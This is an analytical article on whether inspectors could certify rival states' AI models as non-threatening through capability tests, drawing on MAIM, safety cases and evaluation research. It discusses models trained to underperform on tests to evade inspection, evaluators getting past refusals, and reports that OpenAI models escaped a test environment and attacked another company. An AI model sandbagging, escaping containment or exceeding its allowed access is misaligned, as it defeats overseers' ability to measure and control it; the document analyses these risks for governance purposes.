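# Can International Inspectors Certify an AI Model as Non-Threatening by Testing Its Capabilities?

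## Rival AI projects, deterrence and inspectors who test models

Capability certification is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. Inspectors acting for an international body or a rival state would test an AI model and certify that, on a given date, its capabilities were below the level at which other states would see it as a threat. The idea is part of a wider debate about how to keep competition over advanced AI, chiefly between the United States and China, from leading to sabotage or war. No such inspectorate exists, but companies, government institutes and non-profit groups routinely test models, and the proposal would apply their methods to arms control.

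### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives an influential account of the danger that rival AI projects pose to states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that if a state's rival builds such a system, the rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Both outcomes threaten the state's survival, so it has a reason to stop the project even if it believes the rival is competent and well-meaning.

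One military fear is that advanced AI might yield a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's critical infrastructure in a single attack, which would let its owner subdue other states without changing the nuclear balance. Another is that AI might upset that balance, for instance by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers that now survive because nobody can find them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one state has the rest at its mercy, a "strategic monopoly".

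"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a scenario in which a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. A rival that waits for proof of danger may therefore act too late.

Hendrycks and colleagues list increasingly violent steps that a state could take against a rival's AI project. The first is espionage against the developer's staff and offices. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers steal the model, tamper with its training data, or make chips fail more often than they should. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them, then physical attacks on the same targets. The last step is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

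"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a project is unlikely to be able to protect itself against sabotage by rival states. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. The paper concludes that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to disable the attempt. It calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that the AI superpowers are already in it, without any treaty.

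The historical evidence for this prediction about how governments will behave is mixed. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, is a case of sabotage against a feared technology. The paper also cites Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling the Chinese nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both countries built their arsenals.

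Mutual assured destruction deters the use of existing weapons by threatening retaliation, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to deter states from building something by interfering before it is finished. This difference matters for inspection because a government that wants to apply MAIM must judge the whole of an unfinished project, that is, the people, chips, data and methods that produce models, and every model the project holds. It has to judge from outside, and a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that runs a shopping assistant.

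A state that mistakes a harmless project for a dangerous one may start a needless conflict, and one that overlooks a dangerous project loses the protection that MAIM was meant to give. The threat of attack also works badly if it applies equally to every project. A government that limits its AI to avoid attack needs some assurance that rival states will notice, or it gains nothing by holding back. The regime therefore needs a way to mark some projects as tolerable.

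Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand transparency from one another, including inspection, so that no state has to make decisions based on espionage alone. They cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. They also suggest using an AI verifier, an idea they call speculative. It would examine code and commands inside a facility and report only whether the facility was being used to create new destabilizing models.

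The paper's case for MAIM is in some tension with its rejection of a voluntary moratorium on AI development. It rejects a moratorium partly because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. MAIM is backed by force, unlike a voluntary pause, but it needs much the same information. The paper itself lists defining escalation thresholds and adapting verification to new AI among the "wicked problems" of deterrence, which are open-ended and can't be settled by a technical fix.

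Inspectors could also get that information by testing the models themselves. This approach assumes there is a destabilizing threshold, a level of capability at which rivals would see a model as a threat that justifies intervention. There is no agreement on where that threshold lies.

### How a model comes about, and how evaluators test it

The models at issue are mostly large language models and systems built around them. Such a model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. The weights start out random. In the main training run, software has the model predict what comes next in a stretch of text, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, on thousands of chips or more, for weeks or months. During the run, the developer saves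 copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not destroy the work. Each checkpoint is a working model stored as a computer file, which people can copy, alter or delete.

The main training run produces a model that is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers make it more useful through post-training. They may fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever led to success. Much of a current model's skill at mathematics, programming and long tasks comes from this stage. What a model can do also depends on its scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. The same weights can answer a question in a chat window or, inside a suitable scaffold, spend hours working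 on a computer.

People have to test a particular model to find out what it can do, because nobody writes a list of abilities into its weights during training. Developers can, however, predict some things from the size of the training run. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, so a count of chips gives outsiders a rough idea of what a project might produce.

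A capability evaluation systematically measures what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do or what its developer allows. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, so an evaluator will want to get past the refusal.

Evaluators can test hacking ability with a "capture the flag" exercise, a format borrowed from competitions between human hackers. They build a small, isolated network and install an outdated web application with a known flaw on one machine. They put a secret string of characters, the flag, in a file on that machine that only the administrator can open. They give the model a second machine with ordinary hacking tools, the target's network address, and an instruction to find the flag. They also limit the time or number of steps.

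The scaffold then runs a loop in which the model writes a command and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. In a successful attempt, the model might first scan the target to see which services it is running. It identifies the old application, writes a short program that exploits the flaw, and gains access as an ordinary user. It still cannot open the file, so it searches the machine for a badly configured program that runs with administrator rights, uses it to gain those rights, reads the flag and submits it. A script compares the submitted string with the correct one, with no partial credit in the simplest version.

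A single attempt proves little because a model's output varies from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat each task. They also use many tasks of differing difficulty. Afterwards they read the logs, where they may find that the model refused to try, that a tool was broken, or that the model reached the flag by an unintended route. They then have to decide how to report the result. If the model captures the flag in three attempts out of ten, its success rate is 30 per cent, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts at that rate has a probability of 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97 per cent, of succeeding at least once. A threshold therefore has to specify which figure it uses.

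The test result also depends on how hard the evaluators work to get the model to perform as well as it can. This work is called elicitation. Better instructions, more tools, more attempts or some additional training may all raise the score.

### Inspectors and invited evaluators

Most outside testing of advanced models now happens by invitation. A developer asks an institute or non-profit group to examine a model, agrees terms and supplies access. The developer may well hope for a reassuring report, but it also has reason to want an accurate one, because it will be held responsible for dangerous abilities that customers discover later. If a score looks oddly low, the evaluator can ask the company's engineers what went wrong and usually get a helpful answer.

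The inspectors discussed here act for an international body or a rival state, and they cannot assume that the inspected state and the developers under its authority are honest. The inspected side has an incentive to score low, because a low score earns the certificate, and the certificate may protect its data centres from attack. It also controls the building, the computers, the model and the engineers who answer questions. It could train the model to do badly on the test, present a weaker model than the one it uses, or leave its strongest model undeclared.

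Nuclear inspection is only partly comparable to testing AI models. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure and sample nuclear material to check that states are not diverting it to weapons. A state can hide uranium from inspectors, but it cannot make the uranium give a different reading when they are present. Developers, however, can train a model to respond differently when its input looks like a test.

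The inspected state also has reason to be suspicious. Inspectors with full access might copy the weights, the theft of which is already a step on the MAIM ladder, or learn how the developer trained them. They would also learn where the machines are and how the site gets its power and cooling, which a saboteur would need to know. An honest government may therefore refuse deeper access for the same reasons a cheating one would give, so inspectors can learn little from a refusal. The AI verifier that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine is meant to ease this problem by revealing only a verdict. Both sides would still have to trust the verifier, and it is hard to see either one letting the other build it.

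### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Diplomacy has not yet reached any of these difficulties. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. A fourth meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

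At the September summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com quotes both official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

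In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could give the two countries some common methods, which any later inspection would need, but each country would still be testing its own models.

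After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general, with Xi calling for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

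None of this lets one state check what the other's models can do. An incident channel carries only what the sender chooses to report, and the military understanding concerns how states use AI, regardless of its capabilities. As of early December 2026, the two governments have announced no agreement on inspection. The American position is also discouraging for anyone who wants an international inspectorate. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology at Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

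## The argument from a passed test to a finding of no threat

When a model passes a capability evaluation, inspectors know that on a certain day, with certain tools and a certain number of attempts, it scored below a line on a certain set of tasks. (Passing here means scoring low: a model that captures every flag has failed the inspection.) A certificate turns that score into a finding that the model was below the destabilizing threshold. A rival deciding whether to sabotage the project wants to know something larger, namely whether the project as a whole will threaten it in the coming months. Seven premises connect the score to that conclusion:

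1. The states have defined a threshold, and the test measures where a model stands in relation to it.
2. The inspectors' elicitation was good enough to bring out the full ability of a model that was not hiding anything.
3. Neither the developer nor the model held performance back.
4. The model will not grow past the threshold while the certificate lasts.
5. The model that the inspectors tested is the one that the project uses.
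6. The project has no stronger model that lies above the threshold.
7. The project cannot soon make one.

The conclusion needs all seven premises. Suppose the agreed threshold concerns hacking, and the model is a poor hacker but very good at finding submarines in sonar data. The other six premises may all hold, and the rival still has something to fear. Or suppose everyone is honest, but the inspectors test the model in a plain chat window, and the same weights would have crossed the threshold with a good scaffold. Even excellent elicitation might miss the capabilities of a model whose developer had trained it to do badly on tests.

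A certificate that is accurate when issued can be out of date a month later if the developer has put the model through more post-training. The developer may also have given inspectors a different file from the one running in the data centre. Even if the file is the right one, there may be a more capable, undeclared model in another building. If no such model exists yet, the project may have the chips and data to produce one, and a training run that will finish in three weeks.

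If a premise is false, the project may still be harmless, but the rival has no more reason to believe so than it had before the inspection.

### The inability argument

Much of this reasoning comes from safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given use. Companies in nuclear energy, aviation and railways already write them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could include in one, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like showing that the robber is an infant, a control argument is like showing that he is in jail, and a trustworthiness argument is like showing that he does not steal. A deference argument is like having the head of the security firm vouch that the diamond is safe, a role that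 trusted AI advisers might one day play.

The inability argument, applied to AI, holds that a model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. The developer has to support six claims. The first is that a red team, meaning specialists who play the attacker, has worked out how people or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. The second is that the team has designed proxy tasks, harmless stand-ins for the attacks, such that a model unable to do the tasks could not carry out the attacks either. The third is that the model cannot do these tasks even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations, and the fourth is that such fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do. The fifth is that the model will stay incapable for as long as the developer deploys it, even if it learns or someone modifies it. The sixth is that the red team is good enough at finding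 attacks to compete with real users and with the model.

Clymer and colleagues rate this argument as practical and potentially strong, but they expect it to fail for very capable systems. It works best with a wide safety margin, which a developer can demonstrate by showing that the model also fails easier versions of the tasks. The early language model GPT-2 would pass the test comfortably, but a system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities already. The argument is therefore weakest for the projects that rivals would most want certified.

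*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) works out the argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. One is that the model cannot raise a person without hacking skills to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The evidence for this is a score on capture-the-flag tasks. To infer the claim from the score, the developer must assume that the tasks resemble real hacking, that the pass mark reflects what real attackers can do unaided, and that the evaluators elicited the model's abilities well enough. The template states such assumptions separately so that a reviewer can challenge them. It also lists "defeaters", known ways in which a claim could fail. For example, commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model is bad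 at.

The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. If each of the seven premises above has a 95 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or about 70 per cent. They are not independent, because a state that hides one thing will probably hide others. This makes the chance that all seven are true higher than 70 per cent, but it can never be higher than the chance that the least likely premise is true.

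### When the developer is the adversary

In a safety case, the developer describes its own system and argues that it is safe to deploy, and a regulator checks the argument. None of the six claims therefore covers whether the developer has handed over the right model or keeps a better one elsewhere. Inspectors in a rival's data centre have to establish both and also judge what the project could build next.

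Inspectors also face a stronger opponent than the evaluators in a safety case do. A safety case about misuse mostly concerns outsiders, and the evaluators can have advantages over them, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version that does not refuse requests. In an inspection, the potential misuser is the inspected state. Its engineers know the model better than the inspectors do, and they can go on improving its performance for months after the inspection. They may also have better training data. Goemans and colleagues note that a nation state could fine-tune a model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities that evaluators have never seen.

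Certification has to rest on inability alone, because a developer's other arguments would not reassure a rival state. A developer whose model has become too capable for an inability argument can make a control argument, which relies on safeguards. But filters that stop customers from planning cyberattacks do not constrain a government that can order the developer to remove them. Evidence that the model is trustworthy would also be little comfort, since a model that faithfully does what its owner wants may be exactly what the rival fears.

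Developers are finding it harder to claim that their models lack dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on this claim and that later ones would need a different argument, because models would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. The American company Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the company's most objectively scored tests, which left it relying on noisy trends and staff impressions of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, acknowledges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company still judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of what novel weapons would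 require. Anthropic made these judgments with full access to its own model and staff, which inspectors would not have.

### Lower bounds and negative claims

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, propose that regulators make developers write down and defend the assumptions behind any claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Even when nobody cheats, such a claim about an existing model rests on three main assumptions: that evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart argue that these assumptions may be justifiable where the danger is human misuse, but they find no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might take a route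 that no human thought of.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but when a model fails, there is no principled way to tell whether the evaluators got the best out of it. A change of scaffold once raised a model's success rate on a class of software flaws from 5 to 71 per cent. They think more thorough testing of the same kind cannot remove this limit. They make an exception in principle for misuse, where evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. But they doubt that evaluators could match a nation state, which is the case an arms inspector has to deal with.

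They are equally doubtful about forecasts. Developers hope to see weaker "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones appear, so that they can stop in time. Nobody can guarantee that the precursors will come first, or that the gap will be wide enough to notice. The same doubt applies to the premises about the model's later growth and the project's next model, because both are forecasts.

The point about lower bounds has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Its more than 100 contributors include experts from the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, among them staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. On this view, inspectors cannot yet issue the strongest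 form of certificate, which would state that a model lacks a given harmful capability.

Arms control has long had a similar difficulty with negative claims. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an inspected party can show it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as a state can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. Showing that it lacks the capability may take a great deal of evidence of different kinds. Likewise, it can give a credible account of what one research team does, but it can hardly show that no other team exists.

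Verification regimes cope with this in several ways, according to Harack and colleagues. They start from declarations, which make definite claims that inspectors can check, and they look separately for anything the Prover left out. They can also track an input that is in limited supply. If inspectors know how many AI chips a country has and what most of them are used for, the country has little computing power left for secret work, unless it also makes chips in secret. A capability evaluation helps only with checking declarations, not with finding omissions or counting chips.

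### How far a pass should reassure a rival

A pass sets no upper bound on a model's abilities, but if inspectors search hard for a dangerous ability and do not find it, the model is less likely to have it. How much less likely depends on the chance that the search would have found the ability if the model had it. Inspectors can calculate the change with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

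Take some invented figures. Before the inspection, a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is over the threshold. The test catches 80 per cent of models that are over it, and it wrongly fails 5 per cent of those that are not. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be over the threshold. The test would catch 80 of them and pass 20. Of the 900 harmless models it would fail 45 and pass 855. A pass therefore leaves this probability that the model is over the threshold:

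(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3 per cent

A fail raises the probability to 80 out of 125, or 64 per cent.

If the inspected state hides its model's strength well enough to cut the catch rate to 20 per cent, the test passes 80 of the 100 dangerous models along with the same 855 harmless ones. A model that passes then has an 80 in 935, or 8.6 per cent, probability of being dangerous. The rival started with an estimate of 10 per cent, so it has learned almost nothing from the pass. A fail would still have raised the estimate to 31 per cent.

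So a fail is stronger evidence for the rival than a pass, whether or not the inspected state hides anything. If the state hides nothing, a fail multiplies the odds that the model is over the threshold by 16, while a pass divides them by a little under five. If it does hide something, a fail still multiplies the odds by four, but a pass divides them by only 1.2. Inspectors can also check a fail by reading the logs and running the task again. They have no comparable way to check a pass, because they would be looking for an ability that did not appear.

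A rival government that initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the model is dangerous will still see a chance of about 17 per cent after the model passes the honest test. Certificates will therefore do the least to reassure the governments most inclined to attack. A second test with the same rates would lower the original 2.3 per cent to about 0.5, but only if the first test missed dangerous models by bad luck. A model trained to do badly on tests will probably do badly on both.

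The catch rate also varies among dangerous models. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a formula for it, assuming for simplicity that danger lies along a single scale. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, the chance of detecting that a model at level *c* has crossed a threshold *t* is 1 − e<sup>−k(c − t)</sup>, where *k* is the sensitivity. A set of tests that catches 80 per cent of models at some distance above the threshold will catch only 55 per cent of those half as far above it. The dangerous models most likely to be certified are therefore those just over the threshold. Inspectors can guard against this by setting the pass mark some way below the threshold, but they will then fail more harmless models.

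## Which threshold matters, and whether a test can measure it

The formula from Bova and colleagues assumes a single scale of danger with a threshold on it, but governments have agreed on neither. They could set the threshold at an ability, such as doing AI research without human help, at a lead over other states, or at a political effect, such as a serious risk of war. Inspectors who test one model can learn a good deal about its abilities, but hardly anything about a lead or a political effect.

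### Abilities, leads and political effects

Several lists of dangerous abilities already exist. "Superintelligence Strategy" names highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, and AI companies define dangerous abilities more exactly in their safety policies. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Inspectors can test for much of this with harder versions of the capture-the-flag exercise.

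People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed such a line. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how its threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of the operating system. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra, though a certificate would have required it to do so.

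The companies also set these thresholds with other dangers in mind than those a rival government is likely to fear most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the lower one concerns help for people with only basic technical training. A rival government is more likely to fear what a model adds to a state weapons programme that already employs experts. A treaty that adopted the lower threshold might therefore forbid models that rivals would tolerate.

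A lead is harder to test for because it depends on how two countries' AI compares. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, estimate that China is about six months behind the United States and doubt that either will get far enough ahead to dominate the other. A comment below their article, written in defence of "Superintelligence Strategy", accepts that a state is endangered by the gap between its AI and its rival's, not by the absolute level of either. If both countries have models that can do AI research unaided, they may see no reason to attack each other, but if only one has them, the other has a great deal to fear. Inspectors testing one of these models would get the same result in both cases.

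A rival could privately run the inspectors' tests on its own best model and compare the scores. It would then know the difference on one set of tasks on one day, but not how much that difference matters. The comment points out that when development speeds up, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability. If AI made research ten times faster, a state that reached that speed three months before its rival would make two and a half years of progress, at the old pace, before the rival reached the same speed.

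Harack and colleagues define the threshold by an AI's political effect. They call an AI "systemically risky" if it creates a credible chance of war between great powers, for instance through a major shift in power, or if humans might lose control of it. Their clearest example is an attempt by anyone to build a superintelligence that acts on its own. They exclude any AI that the great powers are willing to let spread, reasoning that states would try to contain a technology they thought so dangerous.

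Harack and colleagues chose this definition partly because it would still work if developers built AI in a completely different way. That makes it useful in a treaty, but inspectors have no test for it. Whether a model might lead to war depends partly on what rival governments believe about it, and the certificate is supposed to help them decide what to believe. The states would first have to agree on which abilities could produce the political effect, and the inspectors could then test for those.

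### The threshold for automated AI research

The debate about which ability to use as the threshold has centred on AI research, because a model that can do it unaided might soon produce successors with all the other dangerous abilities. Anthropic's policy covers research in any field where fast progress could upset the global balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

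METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the thresholds that other companies use. (METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models.) Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each offer two definitions, one based on replacing researchers and one based on faster progress:

| Company | Replacing researchers | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |
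| OpenAI | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Models could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a roughly comparable cost | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

Inspectors could in principle test whether a model can replace researchers by giving it a research department's work for several months, but they would still need to define success. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI's framework provides no way to tell a "superhuman" research agent from current models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

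Inspectors cannot measure a company's speed of progress by testing one model. They would have to compare a series of models over a year or more and then work out how much of any change came from extra staff and chips. Anthropic gives the example of a company whose chips and methods together normally make its training nine times as effective each year. To double its rate of progress, the company would have to make two years' worth of gains in one year, making its training 81 times as effective.

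METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to make such an estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that an index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

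Anthropic's threshold of two falls well within both ranges, so these figures cannot show whether the company has crossed it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the company's private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. All these assessments were made with Anthropic's cooperation or from its published findings, whereas under a treaty, governments that distrust each other would have to answer the same question.

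### Time horizons and benchmark scores

The best-known measure of a single model's ability in this area is METR's time horizon. METR gives the model a large set of software tasks that people have also done, and rates the difficulty of each task by how long people took. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t*, and the model's horizon is *h*, the curve gives the model's probability of success as

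1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where β determines how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is a half. A model with a horizon of five hours therefore completes about half the tasks that take a person five hours. It usually finishes them much faster, so the horizon is not the length of time it can work alone.

The estimates are very imprecise. METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a treaty had set the limit at 40 hours, a normal working week, the best estimate for Opus 4.6 would have been less than a third of the limit, yet inspectors could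 not have said with the usual 95 per cent confidence that the model was below it.

Cotra explains that the interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do almost all the tasks in the test. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to guess how long people would take. If the threshold lies beyond the hardest task in the set, a model that completes every task may be just short of the threshold or far past it. Inspectors who want to certify strong models therefore need tasks harder than any the models can do, and they need people to attempt those tasks first.

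The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster can tolerate that error because it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, but an inspector needs an accurate figure for the individual model.

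The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule requiring models to stay a factor of ten below the threshold would give much more protection in some parts of the scale than in others.

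METR updated its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The post's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

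A model that cannot design a useful evaluation is unlikely to run a research programme well, so these results might reassure an inspector. But people have to mark such tasks by hand, so a test is likely to contain few of them. With 100 questions, a score of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. A low score may also come from a difference of opinion with the markers.

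A low score can also go out of date quickly. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that forecast much too conservative.

It is hard to tell from any of these numbers how useful a model would be in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, although two of the six top Epoch's index of AI capabilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate,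 the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A limit set in benchmark hours might therefore forbid a model much less useful than its score suggests.

A model's test score is an even weaker guide to its military effect. How much damage a skilled AI hacker could do to a country depends on that country's defences, how many copies the attacker can run, and whether the attacker's armed forces are ready to exploit the confusion. Inspectors could not learn any of this from a test of hacking skill, however precise.

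Developers have the same difficulty choosing measures. Anthropic's policy states that the company cannot yet "give highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has passed a threshold, and leaves room for arguments and judgment instead. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) judged that the survey was weak evidence and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A company can revise its methods after such a review, but before signing a treaty, two rival states would want to know which test would decide whether they had broken it.

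### The dispute over MAIM's red lines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar complaint about the threat of sabotage in "Superintelligence Strategy", which that paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to see when it crosses, and everyone must know where the line is. MIRI argues that MAIM meets none of these three conditions.

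Hendrycks proposed a red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI thinks this is the latest point at which a state could react, because the research might then move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. It also expects "salami slicing" to blur the line, with a state taking many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack on its own. Wildeford and Delaney make the same point, arguing that AI development has no equivalent to the moment in nuclear deterrence when missiles are on their way and a state knows it must respond.

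An earlier threshold, set at models merely capable of automated research, has other problems. A developer trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also get a better AI researcher, so the threshold would cover much ordinary commercial work. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given skill, and later training and better scaffolds can raise its abilities after a test. A foreign government would have to track all of this from a distance.

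MIRI also considers the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspection, but a state needs inspection to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would rather set earlier thresholds that are easier to monitor, such as limits on advanced chip production or on the concentration of computing power in data centres, and it accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

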